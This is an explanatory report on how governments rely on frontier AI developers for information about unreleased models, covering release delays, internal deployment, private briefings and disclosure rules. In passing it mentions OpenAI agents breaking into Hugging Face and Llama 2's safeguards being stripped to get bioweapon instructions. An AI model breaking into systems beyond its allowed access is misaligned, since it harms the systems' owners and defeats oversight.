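# How governments depend on AI developers for information about frontier progress

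## Why developers know more about frontier AI than governments do

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the handful of companies, called developers, that train such models. Governments care what these models can do, partly because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at hacking. But developers have the most capable models for weeks or months before the public can try them, and during that time officials learn about them mostly from the developers.

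Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The standard example is the seller of a used car, who knows its faults. Here, government officials might have to decide whether to warn power grid operators, pass a law, or do nothing for another year, but the developers are the ones who have run the tests.

### From training to release

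A model's life runs through training, internal testing, internal deployment and release, though the stages overlap a good deal.

The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model it released in March 2023, describes the basic steps of training. First the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of internet text. Then the company fine-tunes it on further data, using reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer it towards answers that human raters prefer. Developers now also use another kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns a reward when it passes a test. Staff can test intermediate versions during training, so they may have a fair idea of how good a model is before its training ends, while outsiders have no idea unless somebody tells them.

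Developers let a few outsiders into their internal testing, but they choose who those outsiders are. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting external experts to probe GPT-4, and it eventually engaged more than 50, who worked with early versions of the model. By 2026, developers were also testing models against formal danger thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both wrote that threshold and decided that Astra had met it.

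Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much the models used internally, and the ways they are used, can differ from what customers get. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give a model permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. The company can also keep adjusting the model without ever settling on a version that an outsider could identify. So a government that tests the release version may be testing something more restricted than what the staff use. If the internal version helps to build its successors, it also affects what the public gets next, and when.

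Once a model is released, customers, academics, journalists and rival companies can all try it and find things the developer never mentioned, but they still see only the finished product. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), data or training method, citing competition and safety. Someone trying to forecast the next model would want most of these details.

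### Why the state lacks this knowledge of its own

The state owned or paid for some earlier strategic technologies. The US government commissioned and ran the project that built the atomic bomb, so officials could get the results from their own programme. Private companies developed frontier AI. They own the models, own or rent the computing power, and employ most of the people who know how to train such systems. A government could try to build its own, but it would have to hire people away from the developers, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, put the cost of a single frontier training run at close to $1 billion.

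Private ownership can't be the whole explanation, though. Drug companies are also private, and Kwon and Casper note that they must send trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. The US and EU AI rules that Kwon and Casper surveyed, as of January 2026, impose duties mainly when a model is released. On this view, officials know little about unreleased models partly because legislators have not required developers to tell them more. Kwon and Casper also point out that the gap is hard to close because regulators need information to know what to ask for, but would have that information only if they were already asking.

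They even argue that internal deployment gives off no outside signals, which seems too strong. Employees talk to reporters, companies boast, and sometimes an unreleased model causes an incident that outsiders notice, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But such signals are too irregular for a government to plan around.

The AI Frontiers commentary gives two decent reasons for developers to keep models in-house: safety testing and keeping a useful research tool away from competitors. Its claim that policymakers are "flying blind" is overstated, since it acknowledges a few lines later that a US government centre was already testing some models before release under a voluntary arrangement.

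Developers do not know everything either. They have to discover a model's abilities by experiment, and OpenAI warned that its expert testing of GPT-4 was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Governments have some of the relevant knowledge, since they understand better than any company how hostile states attack computer networks. A decent estimate of the danger from a new model would need both kinds of knowledge, but the developers' knowledge is the kind that changes from month to month.

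These public bodies do much of the work of finding out:

- The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models from inside the country's science and technology ministry.
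- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models and can demand documents from them.
- The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The White House Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates US policy on cybersecurity, and it joined the NSA in a public statement in December 2026 after AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

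### How long the delay lasts

The delay between training and release is easiest to measure for GPT-4. According to its system card, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, seven months later. When ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, running on an older model, the public took it for the state of the art, but GPT-4 was already about three months old. OpenAI spent the seven months testing the model and making it safer, and was still testing the launch version on 10 March. A long delay is therefore not in itself a sign of bad behaviour. A government would want to know about the model earlier, which does not require the company to release it earlier.

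A developer can announce a model quickly and still leave outsiders unable to examine it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claimed a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The company credited an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It had published its safety assessment of Astra just one week earlier. The public learned of the new model eleven days after its training began on 28 August, while training was still under way.

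On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of further results from the model, but not the model itself. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was "working to responsibly release the model". Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts in the batch, in 372 families of results. On 29 November, three months after training began, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not yet public. That may be out of date, because TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a new flagship, GPT‑6.2 Astra, as released on 17 November. OpenAI had not named the model in October, and it is unclear whether Astra is the same system. If it is, OpenAI released it a little under three months after training began, whereas the delay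 for GPT-4 is counted from the end of training.

In the meantime, outsiders had only the results that OpenAI chose to release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, asked for the problems that the model had failed to solve, which are needed to calculate a success rate. The published results also had faults, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Only about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer could check. Hundreds of mathematicians could study the manuscripts without learning how capable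 the model was at anything else, including hacking.

OpenAI has repeatedly obtained mathematical results from models it had not yet released. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* traces a result of May 2026 to an unreleased model under evaluation, and Quartz reported that the ten advances came from Astra before its release. On 26 October OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had made progress on a problem in the mathematics of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI convened five outside physicists to check the claim, and that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, although the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known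 open problem in mathematics.

That last result surprised good forecasters. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that any further problem on the same prize list would be solved before the end of the year. One miss at 10% is weak evidence about their skill, but it is what one would expect if they could see only the released models.

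### What a delay of that length hides

A rough calculation puts a size on the problem. The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. In August 2025 AI Frontiers cited METR's finding that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. In 2026 UK AISI and Anthropic both read the recent trend as a doubling about every four months. If the trend holds inside the companies too, the best internal model is ahead of the best public one by a factor of

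2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a three-month delay in access leaves officials behind by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, and a seven-month delay by a factor of 2^1.75, or about 3.4. If the best model officials can try handles ten-hour tasks, the best one inside a company would handle tasks of about 17 hours with the three-month delay and 34 hours with the seven-month delay. With the older doubling time of seven months, the factors fall to about 1.3 and 2, so the gap depends on the speed of the trend as well as the length of the delay.

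The gap also grows between releases. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, each one three months after finishing it. The newest public model is then three months old on release day and six months old just before the next release, by which time the factor has risen from 1.7 to 2.8.

This example is only an illustration and should not be used in a briefing as an estimate. METR has warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and both internal models in the example exceed that. Skill at METR's tasks may not carry over to the skill a particular official is worried about. Progress inside a company may also be uneven. If OpenAI's mathematics model was a "step change", as the company described it, the factor would have been too low for that model, at least in mathematics.

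Better evidence on the size of the gap is hard to find. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. That is a lot of sources for this kind of story, and the mathematical results also support the claim. But the report contains no independent measurement, and "far more powerful" could mean a factor of two or of ten. Both companies had also released new flagships earlier that month, and it isn't clear whether the sources were comparing the unreleased models with those. People who fear that a model is too dangerous to release have some reason to stress its power, and so do executives with products to sell. A week later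 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a cloud-computing conference that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

Mills also reported that people inside the two companies and researchers outside them were debating whether to keep frontier models internal instead of releasing them to the public. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If developers did stop releasing frontier models, the delay in the calculation would have no end date, and governments would lose the independent evidence that customers, academics and rivals produce after a release.

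## Deciding what a government needs to know, and when

A government will ask developers better questions if it starts from the decisions it may have to make, because most of the facts it could request would be useless to it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US early-warning system based on interviews with 66 experts, treats a report as worth having only if somebody can act on it. It cites Congressman Ted Lieu, who said he could not legislate on fear of frontier models alone and would need a specific danger to prevent.

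A government needs quite different facts to decide whether to warn the operators of critical infrastructure, whether to delay a release, and whether to prepare for AI systems that do AI research.

### Warning infrastructure operators

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to more than 40 organisations. An official who wants to warn banks and power companies about such a model needs to know what kinds of system it can break into, how reliably, and when attackers will have something as good. The developer has the best evidence on what its model can do, but intelligence agencies may have a better idea of when attackers will catch up, because that also depends on rival developers and foreign states.

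Even a basic comparison between models can be hard to settle. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. If he is right, operators needed a warning sooner, because attackers could already use the other models.

Organisations are slow to fix security flaws. CISA, the US agency that helps defend infrastructure against hackers, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. CyberScoop quotes CISA officials citing a Verizon study, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to do so. If officials need another two weeks to check a developer's claim about a model and write a warning, they would have to learn of the model about eight weeks before attackers get anything like it.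 This estimate is rough because a warning about a model does not come with a list of flaws to fix. In June 2026 CISA gave civilian federal agencies as little as three days to deal with the most serious flaws, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*, but its directive does not bind private operators.

An early warning also carries a risk, because a message to thousands of operators will probably reach attackers. That may be a reason to keep the warning vague, but a vague warning is less useful. Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat* reports that Anthropic told Australian operators in April to prepare for AI-powered attacks but did not mention that Mythos was about to arrive, so the operators did not know how soon they might face such attacks.

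*Coordinated Disclosure* includes a hypothetical case much like Mythos. A developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack infrastructure, and tells a government coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA verifies the finding, and federal agencies then use the model to find flaws so that operators can fix them before an adversary catches up. With Mythos, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had been briefed but had no access to the model, so it could not verify anything by testing it. Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the public announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

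### Delaying a release

To delay a release, officials would need evidence that the model is dangerous with its safeguards on, as well as test results with them off. They would also need to know whether other developers have similar models, since holding back one company achieves little if a rival releases an equivalent soon after. No single developer can supply that comparison, but a government could order tests of other models trained on a similar scale, as *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests.

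Governments need evidence early enough to check it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers report early signs of a dangerous capability when they first find them, before release. Voluntary promises are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks to one developer's policy, under which the company would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if it judged that a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Officials relying on that policy would learn of the danger only after the company had made that judgment, and might not be told at all.

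### Preparing for automated AI research

A government wants to know what share of the work AI systems already do in building the next model, how closely people check that work, and how fast both are changing, but only the developers have this information.

How soon a government needs information depends on what it means to do. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government that might ever want to restrain AI development must decide before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running one takes only a few. People with a copy of a model that can automate research could therefore use it to find better training methods on a small, unmonitored cluster. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point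 of no return in advance, so governments should act early.

The weakest step in the argument is probably its reliance on a small cluster, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and large experiments need many chips. Barnett also works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. A government that only wanted to hire specialists or plan for job losses could wait longer. But if there is any chance that it will want to restrain AI development, reports on finished models come too late, so it needs the developers' capability forecasts.

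### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Officials can get some information from sources other than the developer. Barnett points to satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records as ways to find large stocks of AI chips, most of which are in relatively few data centres. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) also suggests interviewing developers' employees, who are often the first to notice an unexpected capability. Public records of software flaws are of limited use because they lag behind what the models can do. Anthropic's update on Mythos explains that finders, by convention, wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw.

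| Kind of information | Decision it serves most | What outsiders can infer | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Warning operators; delaying a release | A guess from released models, announcements and leaks | Test results, or access for testing |
| Internal deployment | Preparing for automated research | Very little, mostly from staff and leaks | Tasks, degree of autonomy, amount of human review |
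| Training compute and hardware | Preparing for automated research | Location and rough size of data centres | Compute used in each training run, and plans for the next |
| Safeguards | Delaying a release | Weaknesses in released models | Safeguards on internal versions, and results of attempts to defeat them |
| Incidents | All three | Those that harm or involve outsiders | Near misses and events inside the company |
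| Forecasts | Preparing for automated research | An extension of public trends | Its own dated estimates |

A government with access to a model can test the model's capabilities and safeguards itself, but it cannot learn from testing how the developer's staff use the model or what the company plans to train next.

### The jurisdiction problem

A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for a model that only the company's staff use. The regulator's authority may depend on how much compute went into training the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has shown that it has authority.

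Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Energy Department demand that covered developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill would ban developers that don't comply from deploying their models, but only when a model left the company, so a developer could break the law for years with an internal model unless an employee reported it.

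Identifying the companies that develop frontier AI seems fairly easy. Officials already know the names of the leading developers, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes frontier development as "relatively legible to the law" because so few firms do it. Identifying the models is much harder.

Compute thresholds help a government decide both what it needs to know and when. A developer has to budget for compute before training starts, so it knows by then whether it will cross a legal threshold such as 10^26 operations. Nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous. A very large data centre also gives a regulator grounds for asking questions, but satellite images of it do not show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

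The thresholds also go out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take between about 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 a year from now, well below the threshold. Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem, without using more training compute. The largest developers will probably stay above the threshold because their training runs keep growing, but smaller companies could reach today's dangerous capabilities without crossing it.

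Notification duties make companies responsible for informing the government. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The resulting register identifies the developers but does not list their internal models. California's equivalent law, SB 53, does not create a register. Both states separately require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, though Kwon and Casper note that regulators have no independent way to check them. These duties therefore keep regulators informed only if companies comply honestly. To catch a company that doesn't, a regulator still needs a whistleblower, a leak or an incident.

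Kwon and Casper consider basing obligations on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work, instead of on a compute figure. That would fit the risk better, but it would depend on the company's own account of its work.

### What to ask about internal models

Even a regulator with clear authority needs a list of questions. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, offer one. They count any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. That is sensible, because a public model may have much greater freedom inside the company. Their questions fall into four categories:

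- Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they take up.
- Usage: what tasks they do, whether they work without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to get them past its monitoring.
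- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

If that is too much, they would prioritise four items, none of which is a forecast: how capabilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures are in place, which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process people review. The difference in capabilities matters most for a warning or a delay, and the amount of human review matters most for automated research.

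They want a report after every significant change, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The previous section described a case in which OpenAI may have gone from starting to train a model to releasing it in under three months. Quarterly reports could miss most of a cycle that short, so timely reporting would depend heavily on which changes the developer considers significant.

Disclosure could encourage companies to race. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish general summaries and give sensitive figures to regulators in confidence. They call the remaining risk minimal because better-informed regulators would improve oversight. Confidentiality does address much of the concern about rivals, provided nothing leaks. The point about oversight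 is weaker, since a benefit can outweigh a risk without making it small. Officials may also want to race, and a government that learns in confidence how fast its companies are moving might press them to move faster.

### GovAI's proposal for Britain

An earlier, more forward-looking proposal, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2023, the same week that three leading developers promised the British government "early access" to their models. In it, Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access would not be enough and proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. The reports would cover a company's tests of a model and their results, along with the amount of compute and the type, number and location of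 the chips.

Officials would ideally get a first version of the report at least a month before training began and a fuller one at least a month before release. A policy manager and two experts would read them. Mulani and Whittlestone gave good reasons for wanting reports as well as access to models: a company might run tests that the government couldn't, some facts can't be learned by using a model, and a report can arrive before the model is finished. Their scheme is better than a quarterly report for spotting the next model, but Charnock and colleagues' questions reveal more about how a company uses the models it already has.

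Britain mostly pursued access. At the Bletchley Park summit later in 2023, companies agreed to work with the new AI Safety Institute on testing before release. Even that was difficult, and *Coordinated Disclosure* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A looser form of the reporting idea survived in the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, which *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* quotes. Companies agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments", "as appropriate". The wording didn't specify when they should report or what they should include, and for most frontier developers the home government is the US government. California and New York instead made regular reports to the state a legal duty.

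### The case against asking for more

Every request takes time from people who understand the models. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process, but did not estimate it. Advanced tests can also take a lot of computing power. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to report to a single body, partly because duplicate requests could make the answers worse.

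Trade secrets are a stronger objection. Kwon and Casper accept that test methods and training details are valuable and could reach competitors through a security breach or a freedom-of-information law. Regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants handle secrets too, so the problem can be solved, but only with secure facilities and staff who know the subject. Limiting the number of readers reduces the risk of a leak, but it can also keep a report from organizations outside government that could use it, such as power companies.

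Reporting could even reduce what anyone knows, because a company has a reason not to run a test if a bad result would bring legal trouble. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that the government promise limits on how it would use the information, and perhaps offer some protection from liability. These measures would probably help, but they would also make the reports less useful for enforcement.

Governments also need enough staff to read the reports they receive. *Coordinated Disclosure* warns that if the law is vague about what counts as dangerous, companies will protect themselves by over-reporting, and that the existing candidates for a central clearing house lack the staff to sort through more reports. The Mythos project ran into a similar problem with software flaws. Resilient Cyber notes that Anthropic reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software in about a month,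 that the maintainers had fixed 75, and that some asked the company to slow down. CISA would also have had trouble handling a large number of reports, since by April it had lost more than a third of its workforce. In June, with CISA's access to Mythos in prospect, Defense One (2026) reported a lack of parameters for using the model.

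## Taking a briefing from a company

Officials learn about unreleased models mostly in private meetings. A company may ask for the meeting because it has found something worrying, or an official or committee may invite the company in. Briefings don't require a new law, they can happen within days of a discovery, and an executive can answer questions that nobody thought to put on a reporting form.

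Briefings also leave little public record. In March 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) gives only the broad subjects, which were how people copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Anthropic was then campaigning for tighter limits on sharing such technology and suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and senior Pentagon official Emil Michael held a virtual meeting about AI safety with Anthropic's Tom Brown. *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, in The Straits Times, attributes news of the meeting to unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Anthropic declined to comment. A Pentagon official said that the department keeps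 in contact with frontier AI companies and that its stance on Anthropic had not changed.

In a briefing, executives may describe a model or demonstrate it, but officials can't run their own tests. The public record, if there is one, is usually a short official summary and whatever attendees tell reporters. A congressional hearing, by contrast, has a transcript, and witnesses often testify under oath. Knowingly lying to federal officials can be a crime even without an oath, but a company in a private meeting generally has no duty to volunteer information that officials don't ask for. Afterwards, officials can issue a warning or ask the company to hold something back, but the briefing itself gives them no power to compel anything. A promise of confidentiality may also stop them from checking the company's claims with anyone else.

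### The closed sessions of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. President Biden dropped in, and his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary also took part. According to the White House's summary, they discussed the need for companies to be more open about their systems, and how to evaluate those systems and protect them from attackers. Biden told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Anything they told him about models still in training stayed private.

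On the day of the meeting, but before it began, the White House announced $140 million for AI research institutes and a public test of several companies' models. In July, seven companies, including the four from the meeting, made voluntary commitments on testing and on sharing information about risks with governments. In October, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. It is unclear whether the meeting contributed to the order. Officials were demanding openness from the companies, so any influence may have run from the officials to the executives. Officials also heard from many other people between the meeting and the order.

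Sam Altman had dinner with about 60 members of the House at the Capitol on 15 May, hosted by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican. Johnson told CNBC that Altman's live demonstrations had amazed many of the members, though Altman was demonstrating ChatGPT, which was already available to the public. The dinner mostly left members with impressions, and anything Altman said there about later models remained private. The next day he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. His testimony put a dated claim about an unreleased model on the public record, where anyone could quote it back to him.

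Lieu introduced a bill for a national AI commission in June. He had already proposed the commission in a newspaper article in January, so the dinner can't have given him the idea. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models at the Senate hearing, but Congress did not create one.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a much larger series, with nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December. More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September, along with 22 guests. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers who had criticised the companies. Schumer told reporters that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

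The Washington Post also reported an argument about Llama 2, a model Meta had released. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his team had spent $800 removing its safeguards and had then got instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such information on the internet. To judge who was right, a senator would have needed the prompts and answers, and a biologist to read them.

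Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to letting technology companies talk to senators in private, and complained that senators couldn't ask questions. Republican Senator Josh Hawley called the event a "giant cocktail party" for the industry. Schumer defended it, saying that people would speak more freely without cameras and that Senate committees were also holding public hearings. He may be right about candour, but that doesn't explain why senators couldn't ask questions, since awkward questions should be easier to ask in private.

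Schumer's office published written statements from many participants, but no transcripts. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a policy roadmap, which called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and suggested that Congress consider a centre through which AI companies and the government could share information about risks. The $32 billion figure came from a federal commission that had finished its work in 2021, so the roadmap is poor evidence that the forums changed senators' minds, though they may well have changed some.

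The same complaint about secrecy came back in 2026. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and that lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

### The Mythos briefing

In April 2026 Anthropic briefed the Trump administration on Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that it had decided not to release to the public. Clark confirmed the briefing on 14 April but confirmed little else. Tech Jack Solutions' *Who Decides Which Organizations Get Access to Frontier Cybersecurity AI?* points out that nobody had verified who called whom, what Anthropic disclosed or what anyone requested.

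The Guardian separately reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had summoned executives from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to discuss the risks from Mythos. Tech Jack Solutions treats this as a single-source claim that neither the government nor the banks had confirmed. The report is plausible, but Clark's confirmation is not evidence for it. Even if Bessent did summon the executives, Anthropic's briefing may not have been the reason.

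Officials then knew only what Anthropic had told them, and a week after Clark's confirmation CISA still had no access to the model. The same article's claim that the government knew "what the lab knows" is therefore far too strong. Later tests by outsiders gave governments firmer evidence. The article argues more convincingly that a briefing creates another information gap, between the officials who attend and the regulators, companies and foreign governments that don't.

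### The encryption disclosures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve, so a model very good at mathematics might find a way to break it. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used methods. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that experts believe even a quantum computer couldn't solve. Two of the US standards for it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

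In late 2026 AI companies told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography. Some of the findings are public and some are not, and a good deal of the alarm came from people confusing the two. Events went roughly as follows:

- On 1 October, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*, the agency announced new post-quantum measures for national security systems. They followed an executive order that President Trump had signed in June, so the NSA was pushing for the change well before its December warning.
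- On 16 November Anthropic privately shared its lattice findings with several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The company also gave the US government drafts before publication.
- Over the weekend of 28 and 29 November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken modern encryption. Independent cryptographers launched a Cryptography Incident Review Group on the Sunday.
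- On 30 November two House Democrats asked the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee to convene a classified briefing. Anthropic published four papers on lattices a few hours later.
- On 2 December the NSA warned of a "significant threat" and called for faster upgrades. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director also issued a joint statement that saw no "immediate and widespread threat".
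- On 3 December White House officials met AI companies and repeated the reassuring assessment. The New York Times reported the same day that the NSA had earlier asked two developers to pause their cryptography research.

Anthropic's published papers came from a Claude model it had not released. One describes a quantum method for attacking the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows more slowly with problem size than that of older methods, so it is faster on large enough problems, but it is much slower at the key sizes in use today. Three independent researchers who read the paper in advance told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that such a machine would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

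The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, also found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. But the group expected researchers to improve the attack soon. Anthropic said its findings had lowered its long-term confidence in this family of lattices, although the other three papers had raised its confidence in a less structured family.

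This worked well as a way to check a company's claim. Outsiders had the drafts for two weeks and could check the mathematics without using the model. But the process frightened people in the meantime. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A company that shares a finding privately with dozens of people should probably have a public statement ready in case the news leaks.

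### The findings that remain secret

Outsiders cannot check the discoveries behind the warning of 2 December, because neither the government nor the companies have published them. At first it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. A US official then told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, but declined to name the companies that had disclosed it. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries the Journal's report, adds that the significance of the findings was unclear.

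The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. No official has publicly confirmed those names.

The NSA's technical guidance tells outsiders little about which systems are affected. The agency told operators to remove several methods that are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, but none of them is currently approved for national security systems, and Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not describe them as broken or weakened. The agency also left the lattice-based standards unchanged and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some older systems, so it probably does not think RSA of that size is about to fail.

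The reported pause is also unconfirmed. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal puts the request weeks before the public rumours. By 4 December, neither the NSA nor the two companies had confirmed or denied the report. If it is right, officials responded to a private disclosure by asking companies to stop research, without using any legal power. It would also mean that very few people could check the findings.

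### Whose word the officials were relying on

The two statements of 2 December sound contradictory, and the NSA signed both. But they can both be true, because the NSA was mainly addressing people who run classified and military networks, and their secrets have to last. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for such cases. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to upgrade the encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. The data is at risk if

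x + y > z.

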